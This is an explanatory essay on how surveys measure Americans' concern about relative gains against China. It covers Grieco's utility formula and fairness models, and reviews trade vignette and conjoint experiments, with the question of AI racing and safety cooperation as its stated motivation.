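# Do people want to beat China even at a cost? Survey evidence on relative gains, AI and safety cooperation

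## What relative gains are and how surveys measure them

A country's absolute gain from a policy is how much better off the policy makes it. Its relative gain is how much more, or less, it gains than another country does. A trade deal that adds 4% to American incomes and 8% to Chinese ones is an absolute gain for the United States and a relative loss against China. Scholars of international relations use the two terms to argue about why governments reject agreements that would benefit them. Survey researchers ask whether ordinary citizens would accept a smaller gain, or even a loss, to stop another country, often China, from gaining more than their own. The question now applies to advanced AI too, where the alternative to racing China may be a slowdown or an agreement with Beijing.

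### Where the distinction comes from

The worry about relative gains belongs to realism, a school of thought that starts from the absence of any government above states. Nobody enforces states' promises or comes to their rescue, so each looks to its own survival, and power matters only in comparison with the power of others. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that two states may fail to cooperate even when both would gain a great deal, because each "fears how the other will use its increased capabilities" (reprinted in the Open University's free online course *China and the USA*). The course adds a second reason, dependence. If one side comes to need the trade more, the other can threaten to cut it off.

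In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco used this idea to criticize neoliberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod. They accepted that states live in anarchy, without a common government, but thought international institutions could still help them cooperate. Grieco replied that they had misunderstood how anarchy affects states. He argued that a state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it expects its partners to gain more, even when its own gain is large. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they aim to stop others from improving their relative position rather than to dominate.

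### Grieco's function

Grieco wrote the idea down as a formula for how much a state values an outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is one's own gain, W is the partner's gain, and k is the sensitivity to the gap between them. When k is above zero, the gap lowers the value of the deal if the partner gains more and raises it if the partner gains less. When k = 0, the formula becomes U = V, which describes a person or state that cares only about its own gain. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies.

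Rearranging the formula gives U = (1 + k)V − kW, so China's gain counts against a policy. This goes beyond ordinary loyalty to one's own country. Someone who values a dollar for an American at a full dollar and a dollar for a Chinese citizen at ten cents shows in-group favouritism, but still counts China's gain slightly in a policy's favour. A survey can distinguish these two preferences only by varying China's gain while holding the American gain fixed.

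Suppose deal A gives the United States 4 and China 8, and deal B gives the United States 3 and China 1. Under Grieco's formula, deal A is worth 4 − 4k to the United States and deal B is worth 3 + 2k.

| Sensitivity k | Value of deal A (US 4, China 8) | Value of deal B (US 3, China 1) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | A |
| 1/6 | 3.33 | 3.33 | tie |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | B |

The two options tie at k = 1/6 because moving from A to B lowers the American gain by one unit and shifts the gap by six, from four behind to two ahead. Anyone with a k above 1/6 gives up a unit of American gain to avoid China's larger gain. A single choice therefore shows only whether a person's k is above or below 1/6. To measure the whole distribution, a researcher has to offer several trades that tie at different values of k.

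The choice also depends on the alternative. Anybody whose k is below 1 would prefer deal A to no deal. The person in the bottom row of the table, with a k of one half, would pick B over A, but she would accept A if the only alternative were no deal. Preferring a deal that favours one's own side is therefore weak evidence that someone would refuse cooperation.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pressed this point against Grieco. He supposed a state that expects to gain 25 from an arrangement while its partner gains 60. By Grieco's verbal rule the state should refuse, since its partner gains more. But with k at 0.7, just under the break-even value of 25/35 (about 0.71), the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state accepts. Lieshout took this as a sign that the formula does not express the realist view. For surveys it looks more like an advantage, because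 the formula treats concern for relative gains as a matter of degree, which survey answers can measure.

Lieshout's other complaint, that Grieco left out the status quo, does apply to surveys. He observed that a state may hate that an ally will gain more from an alliance and still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. A survey question about a deal with China has the same gap if the questionnaire doesn't specify what happens without the deal. Respondents then assume their own baselines, so two people with the same k can give opposite answers.

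There is some reason to doubt that one k can describe how people feel about both being behind and being ahead. Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), in *Social utility and decision making*, fitted similar functions to how individuals judged the outcomes of disputes. Satisfaction rose steeply as people closed a gap that left them behind, then fell slightly as they pulled ahead. Whether the disputants were friendly or hostile strongly changed how people felt about being ahead, but not how they felt about being behind. The study covered personal and business disputes, so applying its result to nations is only a hypothesis. If being ahead is worth nothing, deal B is worth 3 whatever the value of k, and the k at which it ties with deal A rises from 1/6 to 1/4. Grieco also thought gaps in the partner's favour mattered more, though his formula does not reflect this.

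k is also unlikely to be a fixed trait. Robert Powell, another theorist in the dispute, argued that a state's concern with relative gains results from its circumstances, such as how easily a partner could turn new wealth into an attack. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an academic's blog post, follows Powell in treating the degree of concern as something to explain, whereas the old debate treated it as an assumption. Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors but matter much less among more than two. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof.

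If Snidal is right, a survey that mentions only the United States and China describes the setting where relative gains matter most. Respondents might care less about relative gains if the question reminded them that Europe, Japan and India also compete in the market.

### Being ahead, getting more, doing harm

"Beating China" can mean at least three different wishes, though pollsters often treat them as one. The differences become clear as soon as one puts numbers on the wishes.

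One motive is the wish to be ahead, which concerns where the countries stand rather than what a policy adds. Suppose the United States starts at 100 and China at 70, and deal A moves them to 104 and 78. An American who only wants her country to stay in front can accept deal A, though repeating it would eventually put China ahead. If the countries start level, the same gains put China ahead immediately, and she will refuse the deal.

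Another person wants his country to get the larger share of whatever the two countries gain together. He minds that China gets 8 and the United States 4, so he picks deal B whether the United States starts far ahead or far behind.

The third wish is to see China worse off, even at a cost to oneself. An example is policy C, under which the United States loses 1 and China loses 5. Under Grieco's formula, this is worth −1 + 4k, so it beats doing nothing for anyone with a k above 1/4. In the pattern Loewenstein and colleagues found, pulling ahead brings no pleasure, so policy C is a loss however much a person dislikes falling behind. Only a survey question with a stated cost can show which of these describes the public. Support for a policy under which Americans gain and the Chinese lose proves little here, since supporters may want only the American gain. Even a question with a stated cost doesn't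 reveal the motive, because a respondent who would accept a loss to set China back may dislike the country or may fear, as Waltz's states do, what it would do with its wealth.

The blog post on the missed point of the debate, drawing on the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, argues that all gains are relative when two sides must divide a fixed good. When two people split a dollar, more for one means less for the other. First place works the same way because only one country can hold it. A poll question about whether the United States should lead in AI therefore asks about something both countries can't have at once, whereas a question about the *benefits* of AI leaves room for both to gain.

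### The instruments

The simplest survey question asks for an importance rating, such as "How important is it that the United States stays ahead of China in technology?" People can consistently answer "very important" to this and to the same question about safety, jobs and cheap groceries, so the rating doesn't show what they would give up to stay ahead. It also cannot show that k is above zero, because someone who cares only about absolute gains may want the lead for the jobs that come with it.

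A forced-choice question makes people pick one of two goals, which reveals priorities that ratings hide. It doesn't measure strength of feeling, so someone who leans slightly one way counts the same as someone with a strong preference. The result also depends on what the pollster bundles into each option. If the choice is between moving fast to beat China and moving slowly to be safe, a respondent who thinks careful development would win the race has no option that matches their view.

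Neither instrument can show what causes an answer. People who resent China may also distrust trade, have less schooling or watch different news, so comparing them with everyone else does not isolate the effect of resentment. Mutz and Kim gave this reason for running a vignette experiment in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017). In a vignette experiment, randomly assigned groups read versions of a scenario that differ in one detail. Mutz and Kim varied which country gained or lost from a trade policy. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their answers comes from that detail.

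That difference is the treatment effect. Suppose 200 people read that a trade deal benefits both countries and rate it 3.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, while another 200 also read that China gains more and rate it 3.0. The effect is −0.6, a tenth of the scale. With a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1.8), the 95% interval runs from about −0.95 to −0.25, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The second group's average is the midpoint of the scale, so the information lowered support without turning people against the deal overall. An average effect of −0.6 could mean that everyone moved a little or that one person in ten went from strong support to strong opposition.

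Conjoint experiments vary many details at once. Respondents see two packages side by side, such as two agreements with China that differ in the American gain, the Chinese gain, the inspections and the other countries taking part, and choose one. After several rounds, the researcher can work out how much each feature counts on average. This method comes closest to measuring k directly. To use invented figures, if each extra unit of American gain raises the chance that people choose a package by 6 percentage points, and each extra unit of Chinese gain lowers it by 2, then American gains count three times as much as Chinese ones. Setting (1 + k)/k equal to 3 gives k = 1/2. But respondents bear none of the consequences of their choices, and the estimate for one feature can shift with the mix of other features on offer.

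### Samples and sponsors

A poll's margin of error is how far a percentage might be off because of who happened to be sampled. For a result near 50% in a poll of 1,000 people, it is about plus or minus 3 points. It is larger for subgroups (nearly 6 points for 300 Republicans). The margin on one option's lead over another is about twice the margin on each, so a 52 to 48 split among 1,000 people is too close to show which option leads. A change from last year's poll to this year's includes the sampling error of both. The margin doesn't cover the effect of question wording, which in this field often moves answers by more than 3 points.

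It also assumes a random sample. Many of the surveys on China and AI use opt-in panels, whose members signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for small payments. Polling firms weight these samples to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education, but weighting cannot correct for traits nobody measured, such as an unusual interest in technology. Some members also click through without reading, which inflates the measured share of people with rare opinions and, in an experiment, shrinks the measured effect towards zero. Opt-in recruitment is less of a problem for experiments than for plain polls, because random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair. But the rest of the country may not react as strongly.

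Advocacy groups fund a good part of the polling on AI, including groups that want a slowdown and groups that want the United States to build faster. Commercial polling firms usually do the fieldwork, and a sponsor's interest does not make the results false, but the sponsor has a say in which questions to ask, how to describe each side and which results to publicise. Question order also matters. Asking whether AI could cause a catastrophe just before asking about a pause can raise support for the pause, while asking a series of questions about the Chinese military first can lower it. Because the headline percentage does not show these choices, it is worth reading the full questionnaire in the order respondents saw it.

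## Trade experiments that vary who gains more

Before China, Japan was the economic rival that worried Americans. Scholars of relative gains often recall a question from around 1990 that asked people to choose between faster American growth with Japan taking the lead and slower growth with the United States staying ahead. Robert Reich, the political economist who later became Bill Clinton's Labor Secretary, posed one version, and the political scientist Michael Mastanduno cited a similar press poll in his work on American trade policy. The exact wording and percentages of both could not be traced, so they are of little use as measurements. The answer also depends on the growth rates in the question, since giving up half a point of growth to keep Japan behind requires a much smaller k than giving up three points for the same lead.

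In a Times Mirror survey of March 1989, archived by the Pew Research Center (1989), 70% of Americans called rising foreign investment in the United States a bad thing. Around the same time, nearly three-fifths named Japan as the world's leading economic power and fewer than three in ten named the United States, according to *Economic Nationalism and the Future of American Politics* (Teixeira and Molyneux 1993), a review of hundreds of poll questions. By 1990 the public saw Japan's economy as a bigger threat to national security than the Soviet military.

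Few pollsters asked whether Americans would pay higher prices to hold Japan back. Between 1982 and 1991 the Los Angeles Times asked four times whether the government should restrict foreign imports to protect American industry and jobs, or leave them unrestricted so that consumers had the widest choice and the lowest prices. Between 67% and 72% chose restrictions, but somebody with a k of zero could have done the same to protect American jobs. A poll of 1,000 Americans in late 1991 came closer by naming Japan. A majority wanted limits on Japanese goods even if prices rose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans Favor Curbs on Japanese Imports, Poll Finds*. The reported result still doesn't separate the wish to protect American workers from the wish to hold Japan back.

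In a 1988 Roper poll, a 49% plurality thought it was a bad idea for foreign companies to build plants in America, even after hearing that the plants provided jobs for Americans. These respondents were rejecting a gain at home, but not necessarily because of how much foreigners would profit. When Times Mirror asked opponents of foreign investment for their reasons, the most common answer was that Americans should own America (36%), followed by national security (20%) and the loss of economic power and influence (17%).

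Polls also suggest that the hostility had limits. In a telephone poll of 1,776 adults in early 1992, 45% said they generally avoided Japanese products, but the poll's director, John Brennan, told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that he did not think the public was up in arms. He thought Americans held back because they blamed themselves. Consistent with his view, three-quarters of respondents in a 1990 ABC News poll blamed the United States more than other countries for its trade deficit.

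### Rich enemies and named partners

None of these polls held the American gain fixed while changing the other country's. Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro did vary the split in a vignette experiment that they published in 2001. Yeung and Quek, in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (2022), describe the design. Americans read one of twelve versions of a trade scenario, which differed in how the gains fell between the two countries, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. (Ally or enemy and rich or poor make four combinations, so the split of gains must have come in three versions.)

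A sizable share of respondents were "intuitive neorealists", who reasoned about trade the way Waltz and Grieco thought states do. Support for trade restrictions was highest when the United States lost ground to a trading partner that was both wealthy and an enemy.

Fear is the obvious explanation, since a rich enemy can turn its gains into weapons, but the finding about wealth also fits a concern for fairness. A respondent who cares about equality may welcome a poor country gaining more than the United States, because that narrows the gap between rich and poor, but has no such reason to welcome a rich country gaining more. Herrmann and his colleagues also left out any policy under which the partner loses, so we can't tell from their results whether people who resent a rival's gain would support harming it.

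David Rousseau's 2002 experiment was simpler. He asked undergraduates at four American universities, and separately a sample of the Virginia public, whether they would support a trade agreement bringing "small economic gains by the United States but major economic gains by" another country. The other country was chosen at random from Russia, China, Japan and Canada. Respondents were more likely to support the agreement with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan.

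Since everyone read about the same lopsided gains, the differences between groups come from which country was named as the partner. Alliance can't explain them, because Japan was a treaty ally and Russia was not. Economic rivalry is a better explanation, given what Americans had been telling pollsters about Japan for over a decade. But Rousseau's design can't show that people minded the gap more when the partner was Japan, because they might have disliked any deal with Japan, including one that favoured Americans. Testing this would have required a second set of groups to read about the same countries with a different split of the gains.

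### The 2018 experiment

Yeung and Quek ran a version with those extra groups in August 2018, a month after the United States and China began imposing large tariffs on each other. They recruited 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned them to eight groups of about 217.

Half of the respondents read about a win-win policy, a US proposal to remove limits on imports from another country that would raise the welfare of both countries' citizens. Only some of these respondents also read that the other country's citizens would gain significantly more than Americans.

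The remaining respondents read about a win-lose policy, in which the United States would limit imports, making Americans better off and the other country's citizens worse off. Again, only some were told that the foreign losses would be significantly greater than the American gains. In both halves, the other country was either China or an unnamed "Country X". All respondents then rated the policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favor) and explained their rating in their own words.

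| Policy and partner | Average without extra information | Average with it | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win, China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 | 0.0004 |
| Win-win, Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 | 0.08 |
| Win-lose, China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 | 0.006 |
| Win-lose, Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 | 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the extra information made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

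The win-win results fit a positive k, since Americans liked opening trade with China less when they learned that Chinese citizens would gain more. The drop of 0.71 is about a third of a standard deviation, a moderate effect for one added sentence. The average of 3.69 is still above the scale's midpoint of 3, so on average the group leaned towards a deal that favoured China.

In the win-lose results, by contrast, learning that China loses more lowered support by 0.57, even during a trade war. If people wanted the widest possible gap in their own country's favour, this information should have raised support.

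Under Grieco's formula, a policy that harms China ranks above one that helps it, for the same American gain and any k above zero. But respondents gave a higher average rating to the opening that would help Chinese citizens (4.40) than to the limits that would hurt them (3.39). The comparison is imperfect because one policy removes import limits and the other imposes them, and some people have views about that regardless of who gains. One respondent wrote, "Business does not need government interference. Free trade!" Others may have doubted that import limits would make Americans better off.

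Yeung and Quek also counted respondents who answered 4, 5 or 6 as supporters. In the win-win groups, the extra information cut the share of supporters by 10.7 percentage points for China and 5.9 for Country X. In the win-lose groups, it cut the share by 8.2 points for China and 14.7 for Country X. The win-lose drop for China has a p-value of 0.08 on this coarser measure, so the evidence for the experiment's most surprising finding is weaker than the averages suggest.

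Mechanical Turk workers are not a random sample of the country. Yeung and Quek reweighted the data to match the population in age, gender, education and party, and their main conclusions held.

### Nationalists, hawks and Republicans

To identify people who might be expected to enjoy China's losses, Yeung and Quek asked three-quarters of the sample whether everyone should support their country even when it is wrong, and classified those who agreed as nationalists. Among nationalists, the aversion to the other side gaining more was especially strong when the partner was China rather than Country X, and the reluctance to inflict larger losses was weaker. Hawks and Republicans showed the same pattern as nationalists, while doves and non-Republicans showed the same pattern as non-nationalists.

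This fits the idea that k is larger for a disliked rival, but the groups are small. The 1,305 people who answered the nationalism question averaged about 163 per version of the scenario, before the split into nationalists and others. Nationalism was also not randomly assigned, so other traits that nationalists share could explain the pattern.

The aversion to China's larger gain is not confined to Republicans, though it seems stronger among them. Among the 297 respondents who were not Republicans, average support for opening trade with China fell from 4.71 to 4.13 when they learned that China would gain more (p = 0.007). If Republicans were spread evenly over the two versions, their support must have fallen by about a full point. An earlier study by Mutz and Kim, which varied the trading partner's jobs rather than who gained more, found no effect in its full sample. Yeung and Quek suspect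 that resentment of foreign gains and reluctance to cause foreign losses cancelled each other out in that study.

### Why people objected to larger foreign losses

Yeung and Quek attribute the win-lose result to other-regarding preferences, meaning that respondents cared about what happened to the foreigners for its own sake. To check this, they took 883 written explanations from the win-lose groups, dropped 115 as uninterpretable and sorted the rest by whether the writer expressed concern for others, national self-interest, fear of retaliation or something else.

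When the partner was China, the share of explanations that expressed concern for others was 16 percentage points higher among people who had read about the larger losses, and the share that expressed self-interest was 16 points lower. For Country X, concern for others was 13 points higher and self-interest was 16 points lower. Most of those who expressed concern for others said they did not want to hurt foreigners or make them suffer. Some appealed to fairness, and a small minority described themselves as citizens of the world. Two automated counts of moral vocabulary, one using a published dictionary and one using the researchers' own, were consistent with the hand coding.

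This is decent but not decisive evidence. People wrote their reasons after choosing a rating, and "I don't want anyone to suffer" is a more flattering reason than "I don't believe it would work". Those who had just read that Chinese citizens would lose heavily were also already thinking about suffering. Many may have meant what they wrote, but their explanations can't prove that concern for the Chinese lowered their ratings.

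Fear of retaliation is one rival explanation. China might retaliate more harshly if it lost more, and in the summer of 2018 Beijing was answering American tariffs with its own. Yeung and Quek offer two findings against this explanation. The share of explanations that mentioned retaliation was no higher among people who read about the larger losses, and risk-averse respondents, who should worry most about retaliation, were not systematically more opposed.

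The difference between partners also casts doubt on fear of retaliation as the explanation. China had the means and the will to retaliate, while respondents knew nothing about Country X, so fear should have produced a larger drop for China, but the drop was smaller. Some respondents may still have feared retaliation, since a rise of a few points in a rare category would be hard to detect with about 190 usable explanations per group.

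Concern for total welfare is harder to dismiss. The added sentence made the foreign loss bigger and also told people that the world as a whole would be worse off. Suppose Americans gain 2. If the Chinese lose 1, the total rises by 1, and if they lose 6, it falls by 4. Somebody who counts every person's welfare equally would support the policy in the first case and oppose it in the second, even without a special aversion to doing harm. Yeung and Quek acknowledge this. Very few respondents gave this reason in writing, but all who did had read the added sentence.

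A future experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the foreign loss while keeping it below the American gain. With Americans gaining 2, one group would read that the Chinese lose 0.5 and another that they lose 1.5. The total rises either way, so a person who cares only about the total would approve of both. If support were lower in the second group, a reluctance to cause harm would be the better explanation.

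Either way, the win-lose result means that many Americans gave Chinese citizens' welfare some positive weight in 2018. That matters more to whether people want to beat China than the exact form of the weight.

### Why a single k does not fit

No single value of k in Grieco's formula fits both halves of the experiment. Support fell in the win-win groups when China gained more, which requires a positive k, but it also fell in the win-lose groups when China lost more, which requires a negative k.

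Two economists, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, proposed a formula in 1999 that does better, and Yeung and Quek draw on it. It has separate weights for being behind and being ahead, and both count against an outcome:

U = V − α(W − V) when the other side gains more

U = V − β(V − W) when one's own side gains more

α is the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead. The gains in the next table are invented, because the respondents read no figures. The table sets k and α at 0.4 and β at 0.3, and shows the values beside respondents' ratings of the policies towards China.

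| Policy towards China | Gains (US, China) | Value under Grieco | Value under Fehr and Schmidt | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win, no split stated | 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.40 |
| Win-win, China gains more | 2, 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.69 |
| Win-lose, size of loss not stated | 2, −1 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 3.39 |
| Win-lose, larger Chinese loss | 2, −6 | 5.2 | −0.4 | 2.82 |

Grieco's formula ranks the last policy highest of the four, but respondents liked it least. The two-weight formula puts the policies in the same order as the ratings. This match is loose, because the gains are invented and different ones would give a different order. But no choice of gains makes a positive k fit the ratings in the win-lose rows. The pattern also resembles the one Loewenstein and colleagues found in personal and business disputes.

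If this is how people judge trade deals, the drop in the win-win groups is no longer clear evidence of rivalry. Someone who dislikes lopsided deals would object to China gaining twice as much as the United States, but would object equally to the reverse. Fear of a stronger China would also produce the drop. Plain altruism can't explain it, because an altruist would be pleased that the Chinese gain more.

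Yeung and Quek conclude that people "want to gain more than their foreign trade partner", but they observed only that people dislike doing worse than the partner. As they acknowledge, no respondent read about a win-win deal in which Americans gained more. Including such a group would help to distinguish rivalry from fairness. If its support rose above the 4.40 baseline, that would suggest a wish to be ahead, while a fall would suggest a concern for fairness.

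### What the comparison groups assumed

The 4.40 baseline is hard to interpret. Yeung and Quek deliberately did not tell the win-win comparison groups that the gains were equal, because mentioning equality might have made people think about fairness. As a result, nobody knows what split those respondents had in mind. Americans had spent two years hearing from Donald Trump that China was winning at trade, so some of them must have assumed that China would gain more and learned nothing new from the added sentence. The drop of 0.71 therefore measures the effect of being told that China gains more, and the effect of unequal gains compared with equal ones could well be larger.

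Before reading anything about the split, respondents rated the win-win deal lower with China (4.40) than with Country X (4.89). The 0.49 gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.006). Part of it may come from people who already expected China to take the larger share, and part from dislike of China regardless of the split.

Respondents also had to guess the size of the gains, because "significantly greater" could mean 50% more or ten times as much. Without numbers for the gains, nobody can compute k, or α and β, from these ratings.

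### Is China different from Country X?

Yeung and Quek say that concern about relative gains is particularly strong when the partner is China. In the table, the drop for China is highly significant and the drop for Country X is not, but this does not show that the two drops differ, which would require testing the difference directly.

The win-win drops are 0.71 and 0.29, a difference of 0.42. Based on the published figures, the standard error of that difference (the typical size of its random error) is about 0.26. The difference is 1.6 standard errors from zero, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.93, which includes both no difference and a difference larger than the whole China effect. In the win-lose groups, the drops differ by 0.23, or 0.8 standard errors.

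Both differences suggest less generosity to China. Together they come to 0.65, or about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Rousseau's respondents also treated different partners differently, and the nationalists in the 2018 sample reacted more strongly to China than to Country X, so the rival's identity probably makes some difference. The experiment was too small to measure how much. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.42 would take about three times as many people per group.

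Respondents might have been kinder to China in this study than they would be in another setting, for two reasons. The scenarios described the welfare of Chinese *citizens*, and people may find it easier to wish a government ill than a population. Yeung and Quek suggest testing a version about countries instead. They also ran their survey before American opinion of China worsened sharply in the years after 2018. At the time, about half of Americans viewed China unfavourably and 38% favourably, so the sample included many people who did not dislike it.

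### The missing price

Americans gain in every version of the 2018 scenarios, including the win-lose policy, which hurts the Chinese. Supporters of that policy therefore never had to accept an American loss to harm the Chinese. None of the scenarios resembled policy C, under which the United States loses 1 so that China loses 5.

People in the win-win groups who opposed opening trade with China because the Chinese would gain more were giving up a stated benefit for Americans, which is easier than accepting a loss. The 10.7-point fall in support suggests that, on balance, roughly one person in nine stopped supporting trade after learning about China's larger gain.

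Respondents rated imposing limits on China 3.39 on average when they did not know how large the Chinese losses would be, and 2.82 when they knew the losses would exceed the American gains. If they are this unenthusiastic about harming China when the US gains, they should be even less enthusiastic when the US loses, at least for ordinary trade in goods. This might not hold where people believe that China's gain threatens their own safety, because they could then see lost income as the price of protection.

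## Why people mind China's gains: group loyalty, zero-sum beliefs and fear of decline

An American may object to China gaining more from a deal for several reasons. She may put Americans first, like to see her country on top, believe that China's gains come at Americans' expense, think the split unfair, or worry about what a richer China will do. People with these different reasons give the same answer to most poll questions, but they would react differently if the terms changed. A more even split would satisfy someone who minds unfairness, and proof that China could not spend the money on missiles would reassure someone who fears a stronger China, but neither would do much for someone who wants the United States on top.

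### Putting Americans first

For *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim surveyed a probability sample of 2,350 Americans in December 2013. Respondents read a short description of a trade policy that would change the number of jobs in the United States and in an unnamed partner country. One group read that Americans would gain jobs while the partner country lost them, another read the reverse, and another read that both would gain. The number of people affected on each side also varied, from 1 to 1,000. Respondents rated the policy from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

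In two of the groups, one country gained jobs and the other lost them. Comparing these groups isolates loyalty, because the total number of jobs stays the same and only the winners' nationality changes. Americans strongly preferred the policy that favoured Americans. In the most lopsided version, one American lost a job and 1,000 foreigners gained jobs, and only 22% were in favour. Respondents rated this policy below one in which one American gained a job and 1,000 foreigners lost theirs.

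Respondents favoured their own country even when they rejected the idea that Americans are superior, though the preference was stronger among those who accepted it. One respondent wrote, "I live in this country so I would choose a person from this country."

*How Much is One American Worth?* (Mutz and Lee, 2020) tried to estimate how many foreign jobs people value as much as one job at home. It used the American answers from 2013 and repeated the experiment with 2,000 Canadians in 2016. The paper compared support for a policy under which the home country gains and its partner loses with support for the reverse, as the number of foreign jobs increased. Where the two policies have equal support, people value that number of foreign jobs as much as one at home. Among Americans, support was still unequal at 1,000 foreign jobs to one American job. Taken literally, this means the average American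 in the sample valued one American job above 1,000 foreign ones.

That is probably too literal. Support barely changed as the number of foreign jobs rose, as Mutz and Lee had expected from research on public goods. People who say they would pay more tax for a cleaner environment, for example, hardly react to the size of the bill. Many respondents seem to have applied the rule that a policy is bad if Americans lose jobs, without weighing the numbers.

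Loyalty gives people no reason to mind a foreign gain that doesn't hurt Americans. The two groups in which Americans gained jobs provide a test, because the partner gained in one and lost in the other. Their average ratings were 2.78 and 2.74, a difference well within chance. On average, then, Americans wanted American jobs and were indifferent to what happened abroad, but individual respondents disagreed with each other.

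### A taste for hierarchy

Social dominance orientation is a preference for hierarchy over equality between groups. The questions that measure it don't mention any particular nation, and Mutz and Kim asked them two to three months before the experiment, so the trade scenario could not have influenced the answers.

People who scored below the median preferred the policy that created jobs in both countries. Those above the median preferred the policy that destroyed the partner's jobs, although the American gain was the same under both. The sample as a whole therefore appeared indifferent.

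Psychologists call the extreme form of this preference "Vladimir's choice", after a folk tale that Mutz and Kim retell. God offers a peasant named Vladimir any wish, but his neighbour Ivan will receive double. Vladimir asks God to take out one of Vladimir's own eyes. Nobody in the 2013 experiment faced such a choice, because Americans gained in both of the versions compared here. The high scorers therefore showed that they liked the other side to lose when this required no sacrifice from Americans.

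Mutz and Lee cite a 1971 laboratory study in which Henri Tajfel and colleagues sorted people into arbitrary groups and let them distribute rewards. Participants typically gave up some of their own group's reward if doing so put their group ahead of the other. Small rewards for arbitrary groups are very different from national income, though, so the study shows at most that the impulse exists.

The Canadian results suggest that social dominance does not always make people resent a partner's gain. Canadians who scored high and low on social dominance were equally happy with the policy that benefited both countries, but high scorers were happier with the policy that hurt the partner. In the United States, high scorers also liked the mutually beneficial policy less than low scorers did.

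As with the nationalists in the 2018 experiment, other traits may explain part of the difference, since high scorers in the American sample were also more likely to be white, conservative and Republican.

### Believing that one side's gain is the other's loss

In the survey that preceded the experiment, half of Americans said that trade helped employment in partner countries and hurt it at home. Only 11% thought it helped both. Mutz and Kim classed the first view as a zero-sum belief about trade. Holding it was almost uncorrelated with social dominance (−0.03). Zero-sum believers tended to be older, better educated and richer, whereas poorly educated men tended to score higher on social dominance.

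Americans without a zero-sum belief liked the policy better when the partner gained too. Those with the belief leaned the other way, but it is unclear how strongly. Mutz and Kim write that this group found the policy that hurt the partner "far more attractive", while Mutz and Lee, analysing the same Americans, describe mutual gain as only slightly less desirable. The milder description is safer to rely on.

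A zero-sum belief differs from a wish to beat China because it is a belief about how much the United States will gain. Suppose a person cares only about Americans but thinks that for each unit China gains, the United States loses 0.3 units somewhere else. She values deal A (4 for the United States, 8 for China) at 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 and deal B (3 and 1) at 3 − 0.3 = 2.7, so she picks B. Her choice makes her look like someone with a positive k, although she gives no weight to the gap between the two countries.

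Believing that China's gains hurt Americans can lead to exactly the same choices as preferring not to fall behind China. Grieco's formula, (1 + k)V − kW, ranks deals in the same order as V − cW when c = k/(1 + k), where c is the believed loss to Americans from each unit of Chinese gain. A c of 0.3 therefore produces the same choices as a k of about 0.43. Researchers can't separate the belief from the preference by varying the two countries' gains, however many deals they offer. They would have to change the belief, for instance by explaining convincingly why the American figure already includes every indirect loss, and see whether people still object.

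The 2013 experiment gives weak evidence that beliefs matter. After rating the policy, respondents said how much they thought each country would gain. They thought Americans would gain more when the partner country lost jobs than when it gained them, although Mutz and Kim's policies promised Americans the same gain. Part of the limited enthusiasm for mutual gain may therefore come from people who thought it meant less for the United States.

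Mutz and Kim conclude that changing the zero-sum belief probably offers the best chance of changing how Americans see trade. Loyalty to one's country seems much harder to change.

The Canadian results offer some support for this conclusion. Only 27% of Canadians held zero-sum beliefs, and they preferred mutual gain to a policy that hurt the partner, while Americans were indifferent between the two. Mutz and Lee attribute the difference to a more competitive American culture, citing international surveys in which Americans are more enthusiastic about competition. A simpler explanation is possible because the surveys did not name the partner. Canadians may well have pictured the United States, their largest trading partner and a close ally, while some Americans pictured China. The two surveys also took place more than two years apart.

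### Minding an unfair split

The 2018 experiment did not show whether people objected to China's larger gain out of rivalry or because the split was lopsided. *Fair Share?* (Brutger and Rathbun 2021) used a national survey of Americans to test whether judgements of fairness affect support for trade deals. It distinguished equality, the standard that both countries should gain the same amount, from equity, the standard that each country's gain should be in proportion to what it deserves, for example because of what it contributed.

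A deal can meet one standard and fail the other. If China opens twice as much of its market as the United States does, an 8 to 4 split in China's favor is unequal but may be equitable. An earlier version of the study, Brutger and Rathbun's *Fair Play?* (2020), reported strong evidence that both standards matter for support.

But Americans saw a deal as much more unfair when it left the United States behind than when it left the partner behind, a pattern Brutger and Rathbun call "asymmetric fairness". In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this means a large α (dislike of being behind) and a small β (dislike of being ahead).

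That makes fairness easy to mistake for rivalry. Offering a deal in which Americans gain more might not separate the two, because neither someone with a one-sided sense of fairness nor someone motivated by rivalry would object to it. Two other tests could tell them apart. One is to give a reason for China's larger share, such as its larger concessions, which should satisfy someone who cares about equity but not someone motivated by rivalry. The other is to change the partner. Someone with a one-sided sense of fairness should dislike falling behind Canada as much as falling behind China, whereas someone motivated by rivalry should mind China more.

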